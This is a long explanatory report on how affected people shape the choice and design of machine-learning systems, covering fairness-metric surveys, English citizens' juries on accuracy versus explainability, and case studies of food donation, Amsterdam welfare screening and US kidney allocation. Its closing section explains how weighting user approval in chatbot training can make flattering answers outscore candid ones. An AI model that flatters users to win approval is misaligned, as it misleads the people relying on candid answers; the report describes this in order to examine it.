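This is the logistic regression formula applied to the difference between two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as model 1's score increases relative to the other. The software searches for the weights that make the person's twenty actual choices most probable.

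In the benefit office example, sensitivity, the share of applications needing review that a model catches, is 70% for Model A and 85% for Model B. Specificity, the share of the other applications that it leaves alone, is 95% for A and 85% for B. Someone with a weight of 5 on sensitivity and 10 on specificity scores A at 5 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.95 = 13 and B at 12.75, so they pick A with a probability of 56%. Someone with the two weights swapped scores A at 11.75 and B at 12.75, so they pick B with a probability of 73%.

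The weights also reveal r, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. One miss lowers sensitivity by 1/100, because 100 applications need review, and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/900. So

r = (w_sensitivity / 100) ÷ (w_specificity / 900) = 9 × w_sensitivity / w_specificity.

The person who leans towards A has an r of 4.5, below the break-even value of 6, and the person who leans towards B has an r of 18, above it. An office could therefore estimate r for applicants, caseworkers and taxpayers without asking anyone to name a number.

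### Five groups of people, or fewer

Yokota and Nakao used seven metrics. Four measure performance: accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. The other three measure fairness. Disparate impact compares the share of Black applicants whom a model expects employers to hire with the share of White applicants. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison among applicants whom employers really hired. The third, which they call counterfactual fairness, is the share of applicants who are highly qualified and whom the model expects employers to hire. (The term usually means something else, that changing a person's race would leave the prediction the same.)

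A computer then sorted the participants into five clusters with similar weights.

| Number of people | Gave most weight to | Gave least weight to |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| 41 | Equality of opportunity, choosing the qualified | Disparate impact |
| 29 | Nothing clearly | Choosing the qualified, equality of opportunity |
| 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Equality of opportunity, sensitivity |

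The two large clusters contain 89% of the participants, and neither had strong preferences about any fairness metric. If an organisation averaged everyone's weights, the views of the other 92 people would almost disappear. Yokota and Nakao warn against this and recommend checking who holds the minority views. In the cluster of 41, 56% had programmed for more than five years, compared with 35% of all participants. Most of the other differences involve very few people. For example, the cluster of 22 had a higher share of non-White members than the whole sample, but only four of its members were non-White.

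The large clusters are hard to interpret. One group values specificity and disregards precision, while another of nearly the same size does the reverse, which is odd because a false positive lowers both metrics. Overlap between the metrics can produce this pattern by itself. Twenty either-or answers provide little information for estimating seven weights, and when two metrics tend to move together, a high weight on one can offset a low weight on the other and fit the answers about equally well. A study with two or three metrics that vary independently would give more trustworthy weights and would be enough to estimate r.

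The sample was also unusual. It was 89% White and 67% male, everyone had a job, and 94.8% reported having developed at least one machine-learning model. The researchers had not required such experience, so some participants may have exaggerated. If they told the truth, they resembled the specialists more than the applicants a job-matching model would rank.

Indifference to racial gaps may also depend on the setting. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) concerns models that predict reoffending. According to Yokota and Nakao's summary, people considered such a model biased when its false positive rates put African American defendants at a disadvantage. Defendants can lose their freedom because of a false positive, which may make a racial gap seem more serious. It may also matter that the job-matching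 participants had to notice any gap themselves in a table of ten applicants. Yokota and Nakao also cite an experiment by Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in which people put accuracy ahead of fairness more often for predicting cancer than for predicting how severe a case of flu would be.

### When an explanation costs accuracy

Stakeholders and engineers most often expect to disagree about interpretability. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In one study, 170 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that AI be explainable in twenty different uses, even if it performed accurately. The median rating was 4. Reviewing parole got a 5, reporting political news a 3 and organising photographs a 2. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that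 made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Representative samples in the United States and Britain gave average ratings of about 3.7.

In a further experiment, the researchers varied the circumstances of the same decision, such as who should get a vaccine. People wanted an explanation more when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce. But when more interpretability meant less accuracy, they put accuracy first under these same conditions. Asking people only whether explanations matter would therefore be a poor way to predict which model they would choose.

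In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people, most of them in Britain, to imagine choosing a system for an organisation. System A was right in 75% of cases and fully transparent, B was right in 85% and partly transparent, and C was right in 95% and not transparent at all. Each participant considered one use: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring loan applicants, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

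Judging by the average and spread of the answers, about a third of the participants chose each system. The odds of preferring a more accurate system for the medical use were 1.9 times those for hiring or loans and 1.7 times those for criminal justice. But the type of use and the other conditions that the researchers varied explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. People who tend to trust automated systems tended to favour accuracy, while those who like to explore how technology works tended to favour transparency.

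### Two juries in England

The participants in that experiment took about seven minutes. In February 2019, two citizens' juries, one in Coventry and one in Manchester, each spent five days considering nearly the same choice. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. A health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, commissioned the juries to help with guidance on explaining AI decisions.

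From 451 applicants, the organisers selected 18 jurors for each city, matching the English population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment as closely as they could. They also matched the jurors' views on automated decisions to those in a national survey, so that neither enthusiasts nor sceptics would dominate. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses. Three independent overseers checked the materials for bias towards either accuracy or explanation.

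The Jefferson Center, an American organisation that designed and ran the juries with a British partner, describes the programme. On the first two days, witnesses introduced AI and the relevant law, and one expert argued for performance and another for explanation. On the third and fourth days, the jurors worked through four scenarios: diagnosing a stroke, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to charge someone with a minor offence or offer them a rehabilitation programme. They spent the last day drawing general conclusions.

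Every scenario offered the same three systems. An expert system, which follows human-written rules, was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain each decision. A random forest was as accurate as a human expert and could show which facts mattered, but not how. A deep-learning system was more accurate than a human expert but gave no explanation. The jurors discussed the options in small groups, then voted anonymously.

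| System chosen | Stroke | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | 0 (0%) | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
| Random forest | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| Deep learning | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

The medical votes conflict with what professionals often assume. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it. Doctors may also want explanations because they have to answer for decisions that a system helped them make.

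In criminal justice, the expert system received the most votes, but only 15 of 36. The other 21 jurors chose something more accurate. The ballot recorded only first choices. If the eight jurors who chose deep learning preferred the random forest to the expert system, as the order of the options suggests, the random forest would have won a run-off by 21 votes to 15. The largest group of jurors therefore wanted full explanations in criminal justice, but the majority probably did not.

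The two juries heard the same evidence and mostly voted alike, except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors split equally among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the random forest. An employer who consulted only one jury would have found either a clear preference or none, depending on the city.

### What the jurors' reasons add

On stroke diagnosis, jurors thought that speed and accuracy save lives, and pointed out that doctors do not normally explain to patients how they reached a diagnosis. On kidney transplants, one group compared a successful match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know what order the balls came out in. Jurors still expected a doctor to deliver the news and answer questions. Some also asked who would be responsible if an unexplained diagnosis proved fatal.

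In recruitment, jurors valued a more accurate ranking less because they doubted that there is one best person for a job. A rejected applicant could also use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they thought an explanation might help an offender to change and would let people challenge a decision based on biased records. But some jurors saw bias as a reason to use deep learning, because they hoped it would remove the prejudices of individual police officers.

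These reasons are more useful to the benefit office than the vote counts, because no juror considered welfare benefits. An applicant who learns why the office flagged the file can send the missing payslip or correct the mistake. The office's records may also reflect past scrutiny of particular groups. On both points, benefit checks are more like recruitment and criminal justice than the stroke scenario. The office could reasonably expect its applicants to want explanations, but it would still have to ask them.

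The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between medical and other uses. In the medical scenarios, the jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the other scenarios, they heard from professionals who would use the system, such as recruitment staff. Testimony from a rejected job applicant might have made either accuracy or explanation seem more urgent, but we cannot tell which from the study.

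### Is there a trade-off to vote on?

The jurors chose between levels of accuracy that the organisers had made up. Van der Veer and colleagues say they wanted the choices to be clear and consistent across the scenarios, but not necessarily realistic. Hunsicker and colleagues also invented their figures of 75%, 85% and 95%. The votes show what people would choose if an explanation reduced accuracy by that much, but not whether it would in practice.

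Whether the trade-off is real depends on the data. Of the four cases, stroke is the most likely to involve one, because doctors diagnose strokes largely from scans, which suit deep learning. Even for strokes, the jurors were told to assume that the system did better than experts, which was generous at the time. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 25 studies in which deep learning read medical images about as well as health professionals did. Models have improved since then.

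For decisions based on tables of records, it is doubtful that deep learning is more accurate than readable models. A readable model nearly matched the best one in Räz's Swiss data, and deep learning performed worse than boosted trees in Young and colleagues' comparison. Neither study concerned kidneys or criminal charges, but the records used for those decisions are often tables too. A juror who accepted an unexplained system for matching kidneys may have given up the explanation without gaining accuracy.

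van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models sometimes match complex ones, and that there is then no trade-off. They suggest that developers could show users the results of a simple and a complex model side by side. Another option is to keep the complex model and add software that tries to explain its outputs afterwards, but Hunsicker and colleagues point out that such explanations need checking themselves and may not reveal how the system works in general.

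An office should therefore measure the difference in accuracy between its own candidate models before asking anyone to vote on them. In Hunsicker and colleagues' scenario, moving from the opaque system to the partly transparent one meant 100 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. If the office's best readable model were half a percentage point less accurate than its best opaque one, it would make five more mistakes in every 1,000 cases, and many people who voted for deep learning in the scenario might not do so here. If the two models were equally accurate, a panel that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to reject the readable one.

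*Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (McGrath, 2021) criticises the juries' findings on similar grounds, arguing that they could have been different if jurors had been given additional metrics and other forms of explanation. For example, jurors might have voted differently if they had learned that the most accurate system missed more strokes than the others but raised fewer false alarms.

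### Quick polls and long deliberation

Online participants, who had minutes to think, and jurors, who had days, both gave more weight to accuracy in medicine than in hiring or criminal justice. The preference for accuracy in medicine was stronger in the juries, where 86% and 92% chose the most accurate system, compared with roughly 40% implied by Hunsicker and colleagues' regression for the online study. Five days of evidence and discussion may have strengthened the jurors' preference. Other differences could also have contributed. The juries considered stroke, which is more urgent than the eye disease in the online study, the online participants were playing the part of a buyer, and jurors who spend a week together can influence one another. Having a jury vote on the same ballot before and after the hearings would show how much deliberation changed the jurors' choices.

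Polls are much cheaper than juries. Yokota and Nakao paid each participant $2.42, or about $2,000 for the 837 whose answers they kept, while payments to the 36 jurors came to £18,900, not counting the cost of witnesses and facilitators. A large poll can also detect minorities and compare groups, which 36 people cannot do reliably. Researchers can also use a poll to test the effect of its wording. Hunsicker and colleagues described the systems' performance to some participants as an accuracy rate and to others as an error rate. The wording had no significant effect on which system people chose, although the result does not rule out a moderate effect. Participants who read about accuracy did trust their chosen system more.

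Polls mainly lack a way to check whether people understood the question. When half of Simson and colleagues' participants chose sensitivity and half chose precision, nobody could ask them why. In a citizens' jury, a juror who has misunderstood a random forest can ask a witness, and a facilitator can notice the confusion. Jurors' reasons also let an organisation judge whether a preference would apply to a case they weren't asked about.

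Even after deliberating, however, people can choose only from the options the organisers give them. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 jurors said that they were not very comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with automating more decisions without human intervention as systems improve. All 36 then voted for an automated system in every scenario, but the ballot listed three automated systems and no human alternative. Their votes are therefore evidence about which system people prefer if there must be one, but not evidence that people want one.

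A jury in Brussels shows how strong this limit can be. It considered a proposed AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a shortage. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to organise the jury and describe it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026), told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI for this at all, because the research project funding the jury was about AI. One juror later complained of bias and "no debate about if AI is necessary".

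The Brussels jurors also had too little to choose from, because the system was only an idea and the organisers could not say what data it would use or how it would reach decisions. The jury produced a list of principles, such as guaranteeing everyone's primary needs and limiting data collection, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit resembles what expert committees usually write. The English jurors, who considered three concrete systems, produced preferences that a buyer could act on. Poor attendance in Brussels also made it hard to keep whatever balance the selection had achieved. Of the 20 people selected, 14 came to the first of the three eight-hour sessions and 9 to the last.

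Researchers can let participants disagree with all the options on offer. Simson and colleagues let participants suggest an alternative to every question, and a few wrote detailed proposals, though others wrote general comments. People who knew more about AI suggested alternatives more often on the question about sensitivity and precision, so a free-text box may mainly give more influence to those who are already well informed. A "neither model" option would be simpler, and any applicant could use it.

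As in the forecasting experiments, the participants had little at stake. No juror was waiting for a kidney from the system they voted for. If an organisation consulted the people its model would be used on, they might answer more carefully or more selfishly.

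## Case reports: food donations, welfare checks and kidney allocation

In a few real projects, people with a direct stake in a system have helped to shape it. Three are documented in detail: a food-rescue service's system for sharing out donations, Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications, and the formula that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. These cases show what happens over months or years, as organisations decide whether to follow the advice they asked for.

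Nobody repeated these projects without stakeholders, so the changes that followed their involvement may have had other causes. Much of the evidence also comes from the projects' organisers. Researchers and officials probably write up a project more often when the consultation achieved something, which would make involvement look more effective than it usually is.

### Food donations at 412 Food Rescue

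412 Food Rescue is an American organisation whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to recipients such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff choose a recipient for each donation. They had unintentionally been sending 70% of donations to 20% of the recipients, partly because they tended to remember the ones they had served recently. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe how they built a system to recommend recipients, working with the people it would affect.

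Twenty-three people took part: three employees, six donors, eight people from recipient organisations and six volunteers, according to *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the researchers (Procaccia, 2026). None had a background in programming. The recipient organisations' clients, who eat the food, did not take part.

Each participant spent an hour comparing 40 to 50 pairs of made-up recipients and choosing one from each pair. The recipients differed in up to eight factors, such as travel time, number of people served, neighbourhood poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at the clients' race, gender or age.

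From these choices, software learned how much weight each person gave to each fact, as in the discrete choice experiment on job-matching models, except that here people's answers went into the system itself. If β is a participant's list of weights and x is the list of facts about a recipient, the recipient's value to that participant is the weighted sum β·x. The method assumes that people's judgements vary randomly around this value, following a bell-shaped normal distribution with a variance of 1/2. The difference between two judgements then has a variance of 1, so the probability that the participant prefers recipient x to recipient y is

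Φ(β·x − β·y),

where Φ(d) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below d. Two recipients of equal value each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 raises the chance to 84%.

Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and other algorithms, but the linear model predicted people's choices best and was the easiest to explain. So specialists chose the learning algorithm by testing, and the participants supplied the values.

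Fifteen participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each fact. Writing a rule changed some people's minds. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones, and decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. A staff member concentrated on travel time when comparing pairs, but her written rule favoured recipients in poorer areas. The values the researchers collected thus depended partly on how they asked.

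These 15 people then chose which of their two models represented them better. The researchers showed both models as graphs without saying which was which. They also went through every case in a fresh set of 50 pairs where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose their written rule. Among the 14 with complete figures, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the written rules 78%. The comparison slightly favoured the learned models because many participants had retrained theirs after writing their rules.

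One man from a recipient organisation chose his written rule, which predicted 76% of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, so he did not trust his own case-by-case reactions or a model that imitated them. Of the three cases, the food donation case comes closest to lay people choosing between kinds of model, although each person chose only the model that would vote on their behalf.

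### How the models voted

For every new donation, each participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. In its usual form, if there are m recipients, a model gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to 0. A recipient's total is

score(x) = Σ wᵢ (m − rᵢ(x)),

where rᵢ(x) is the rank that participant i's model gives to recipient x, and wᵢ is the weight of that participant's vote. The rule suits models that are sometimes wrong about their owners. Procaccia states a theorem, informally, that if two recipients' true scores are far enough apart, errors in predicting people's rankings are unlikely to reverse their order.

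All but one participant thought the weights should depend on people's roles. Their proposals averaged 46% for staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Since only three employees took part, one employee's vote counted as much as about five votes from recipient organisations or eight from donors. Even the donors mostly put themselves last, because they are not involved once the food leaves their doors.

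The software shows a staff member the twelve recipients that scored highest in the votes, with each group's average ranking of them, and the staff member chooses which one gets the food. Almost all participants welcomed this discretion, since staff know things that the eight facts leave out, but it also lets the organisation ignore the votes whenever it likes.

### What the voting changed

Lee and colleagues tested the finished system by replaying 1,760 donations from five months of 2018.

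| | Staff's actual choices | The participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index (0 = all recipients get the same, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

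The more even distribution does not show that the participants voted wisely. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, more equal than the participants' models achieved, so almost any method that did not rely on staff's memory would have spread the food more widely. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice would only have reached areas of average poverty among the recipients. But a specialist might have achieved the same shift without the 23 participants by giving poverty a high weight in a formula. The researchers compared the system with the staff's decisions and with random choice, but not with a system designed by specialists alone.

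The evidence on perceived fairness comes from interviews. Lee and colleagues report that all the participants felt the process had made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it and in the organisation. Some said they now understood how hard the staff's decisions were. But the interviewers had also built the system, one donor considered it fair because he had come to trust the researchers, and the eight people who dropped out after the first stage were not there to comment. One volunteer was also an exception to the reported rise in trust, calling the algorithm fair but trusting the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

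What the staff learned from the model may have mattered more here than influence over it. They discovered that they disagreed about how much weight to give poverty and whether to favour larger recipients. Several volunteers' models also contradicted the staff's assumption that volunteers cared most about short drives, and a manager could act on that without an algorithm.

It is unknown whether the system changed where food was sent. Lee and colleagues had not put it into use when they published, and Procaccia's 2026 lecture gives results only for historical data. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless presents the design as one way to govern AI systems collectively, though it states that its researchers assembled and operated their own system centrally.

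### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check, was used on real applicants. *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reported its history as part of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city began designing the model in 2019 to replace caseworkers in the first screening of applications. More than half of the investigations caseworkers started found nothing wrong, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors.

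Fraud investigators and data scientists built the model. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also consulted its Participation Council, 15 people who included benefit recipients, their advocates and other representatives from outside government.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque alternatives. An explainable boosting machine adds up the values of the curves it has fitted to the separate facts. With 15 facts, and leaving aside any terms for pairs of facts, the total is

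z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅),

where b is a constant and each f is one of the curves. To learn them, the algorithm takes the facts in turn, fits a very small decision tree to one fact at a time so as to correct some of the remaining error, and repeats this for many rounds. Adding together all the small trees for one fact gives that fact's curve. As in logistic regression, the risk score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

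Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24. Suppose that, for one applicant, the constant and fourteen of the facts add up to 0, and the number of registered addresses adds 0.3. The score is 0.57, so the model flags the application. Without the addresses, the score would be 0.50 and the application would not be flagged. A caseworker can therefore tell the applicant which fact made the difference. The City of Amsterdam emphasised this in its register entry, promising that staff could see which data had led to a label. Neither the entry nor Guo and Geiger's account credits the Participation Council with the choice of algorithm.

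The council did influence the inputs. Officials first presented the plan in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings. Guo and Geiger report that the members' comments led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to drop some that could introduce bias. Age is the only dropped input they name. The 15 remaining inputs did not include gender, nationality or postcode, but Guo and Geiger do not say that the council had those removed.

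In March 2022 the members also wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening every applicant with an algorithm was disproportionate. The 3% figure does not quite fit this argument, because the model looked for applications with serious errors as well as fraud. But the objection does not depend on the exact number, and no change to the model's inputs could have answered it. The council ended its involvement after six months, and the city continued the experiment.

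Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the full council would ever have supported the project, and attributed this to emotion and fear of another scandal. Its members had reason to fear one, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. If the city was never going to stop at the council's request, the members could influence the model's details but not the decision they cared about, which was whether to build it. This fits the argument that the decision to build matters more than the details.

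### The bias before and after the correction

The city ran its first test in May 2022, after the council had withdrawn. It applied the model to about eleven months of recent applications, and experts rechecked the ones the model flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was unfair even though it left out age, gender and nationality.

| Who was more likely to face a wrong flag? | By nationality | By sex |
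|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' own screening | Dutch applicants | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch applicants, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch applicants | Women, by 22% |

The size of the bias depends on how one measures it. The city compared the share of *all* applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports gives this share as 17.7% for non-Dutch and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, the 30% difference in the table. But among applicants who needed no investigation, the model was 70% more likely to flag the non-Dutch than the Dutch. A blameless applicant would probably care more about the larger figure. Choosing between the measures was a value judgement that people on benefits could easily have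 discussed, but neither account describes anyone asking them about it.

To correct the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants shrank from almost two to one to nearly nothing. But the difference between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom nobody had tried to protect. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a correction for migrants in general could still leave migrant women worse off.

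### The pilot and its end

The register entry lists a pilot planned for April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says the model was in live use from June to August. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the old process, was no better at finding those who needed investigation, and was now biased against Dutch applicants and women.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra flags arose because the threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the past cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas the city normally flagged only about 7% of people. The threshold would have been easy to raise, but the new bias was harder to explain.

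It is also unclear how well the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. Guo and Geiger write that a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city unable to compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that the model did no better is based on a comparison with earlier periods.

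In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later said that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify, and that some parties would have been right to criticise him. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council had opposed the pilot partly because of the risk of discrimination, but the project ended because of the test results and because a politician had to defend them. This gives some support to Himmelreich's view that elected institutions are the better safeguard. City councillors, however, learned of Smart Check only in the month when officials had planned to start the pilot, after years of work. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said that the city council was being informed rather than asked to vote.

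Stopping the model did not end the discrimination either, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, said its members had always known that the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wished that the city had dealt with the rising cost of living, the burden of reporting every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of people on benefits, none of which depends on the city's choice of model.

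The city's later description of the consultation leaves out the disagreement. Its guidance for officials on openresearch.amsterdam, *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the Participation Council with "valuable input". It mentions that the city discontinued the algorithm, but not that the council had advised it to. Someone surveying such examples to see whether participation works would count this one as a success.

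The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that had found it was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The decision does not mention Smart Check, so there is no ground for calling it a reprisal, but it shows that an institution can vote to abolish a body that advises it. Under rules that the city amended in 2025, a successor has at most twelve seats and reserves at least six for clients or representatives of their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet*, 2025).

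### The formula for donated kidneys

About 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney. When a donor has not named a recipient, a national system ranks the candidates using a scoring formula rather than a machine-learning model. People wrote the formula's rules and chose its weights, although some of its inputs, such as a patient's expected survival, are statistical predictions. The case is therefore evidence about how the public can influence a system's goals and weights, but not about whether people can choose between learning algorithms.

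*Voices in the Code* (Hendrix, 2023) is a published panel discussion in which the scholar David Robinson summarised his book of the same name about how the kidney allocation formula changed. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, the old system could give a young donor's kidney to an older patient with few years left, or an old kidney to a young patient who would later need another. A federal rule of 2000 required the system to balance efficient use of organs against fair access to them. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that runs the system, began rewriting the formula in 2003.

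Its experts first proposed to maximise "life years from transplant". *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines this as

expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one.

Suppose a 25-year-old would live another 40 years with a new kidney and 15 without it, and a 60-year-old would live another 15 with it and 8 without. The younger patient would gain 25 years and the older one 7, so the younger patient comes first. Nationally, the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would have risen from 7% to 23%, and the share going to people in their fifties would have fallen by about half.

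Hundreds of people discussed the plan at an airport hotel in Dallas in February 2007, including surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke at lunch. He had run marathons and looked after himself for decades, which had delayed his kidney failure. He said the plan would punish him for that, because he would have had a much better chance of a transplant if he had needed one when he was younger.

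Anyone could attend, but who came depended on luck and contacts. Robinson says Grawe heard about the meeting through a patients' group, and another patient became involved because his kidney doctor helped make the policy. People also had to be able to fly to the meeting. Patients without time, money or a well-informed doctor were presumably less likely to be heard, as Himmelreich would predict.

The people who did come could understand the proposal because an independent body that analyses transplant data published graphs showing which age groups would gain and lose, and other people wrote summaries in plain language. Robinson thinks that publishing the raw data would not have been enough. The debate also changed people's views about what would be fair, so a poll at the start would have missed much of what they came to think.

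### The compromise and its results

UNOS dropped the plan to maximise life-years, partly because of objections like Grawe's. Its next proposal would have kept each age group's chance of a transplant roughly unchanged, but matched the youngest and healthiest kidneys with the youngest and healthiest patients. That proposal failed because officials thought it would violate the law against age discrimination.

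The system that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. *Impact of Comorbidities on the Long-Term Survival Rate of Patients* explains that it kept waiting time as the basis of the ranking but gave patients in the best 20% for expected survival after a transplant priority for the best 20% of donated kidneys. The formula thus applies the idea of maximising life-years to only part of the supply. No calculation could have shown that 20% was the right share. Other organs have different rules, and the National Academies' *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System* (2022) notes that donated livers go first to the patients most likely to die while waiting.

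A less prominent change, to how waiting time is counted, may have mattered as much. Waiting time used to start when a doctor put the patient on the list, which favoured people with good medical care, who were more often white. Under the new rules, it starts when the patient begins dialysis, even if they join the list later. After 2014, transplant rates among listed patients became more similar across races. Other rules changed at the same time, and no part of the country kept the old formula for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from the new starting date.

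Some patients may also have lost out. *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* explains that the new rules gave special priority to patients who joined the list late after starting dialysis and to those whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. The study's full title suggests that middle-aged recipients may have borne a disproportionate share of the extra deaths after the change.

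Robinson judges participation by comparing what the experts planned with what happened after outsiders became involved. By that test it worked, since the experts wanted to maximise life-years and got something very different, and many are still angry about it. The test is reasonable but not conclusive, because the original plan might have failed even if no patient had spoken. Federal rules already required a balance between efficiency and fairness, and age discrimination law blocked the second proposal. But in an email that has become public, the chief executive of UNOS compared public participation to putting a toddler's crayon drawing on the wall, and if that attitude was general, it is remarkable that the experts lost the argument.

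How Robinson chose this case also affects what one can conclude from it. He wanted a process that other fields could learn from, and picked this one because it was more inclusive and accountable than most. The Russell Sage Foundation, which published the book, says that there are few examples of such methods in use. The decade of hearings over kidneys shows that the public can change a formula when lives are at stake and a well-funded organisation explains the options, but one can learn little from them about how often this happens.

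Influence over the formula mattered because it moved organs from one group of patients to another. But two other causes of unequal access were hardly discussed. A patient's chance of a kidney could differ several-fold between states because the system allocated organs within arbitrary geographic zones, and changing the zones was not up for discussion. The formula also ranked only patients whom a transplant centre had listed. A centre might leave off someone who seemed unlikely to get good care after the operation, since a failed transplant would count against the centre. The new starting date helped such patients only if a centre eventually listed them. Robinson adds that a court later settled other important questions in a few days, without the deliberation that had gone into the formula.

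The formula is still open to revision. The *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the transplant network, describes work on a single composite score that would replace rigid categories and let people see how much weight each factor carries. The agency invited public comments on the update, which did not yet propose a policy change.

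## Mass user feedback: how chatbot users influence which model is offered

Companies that run general-purpose chatbots collect reactions from far more people than any panel or public hearing could. Few of these users discuss a model with the company. Instead, they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, come back the next day or stay away, vote on a public leaderboard, or protest when the company withdraws a model they like. These reactions affect which model the company offers, but the company decides how much each kind counts.

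### From a thumbs-up to a new model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. After pre-training and fine-tuning, a model goes through reinforcement learning. It writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Users' ratings can therefore shape a model before anyone chooses between finished versions.

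The weight on each signal matters a great deal. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. With w = 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65, so training makes flattery more common. The order changes when w is about 0.43, although users' tastes are the same throughout.

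Next, OpenAI runs automated tests of the candidate's ability and safety, and experienced staff talk to it at length. Finally, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

### The update of April 2025

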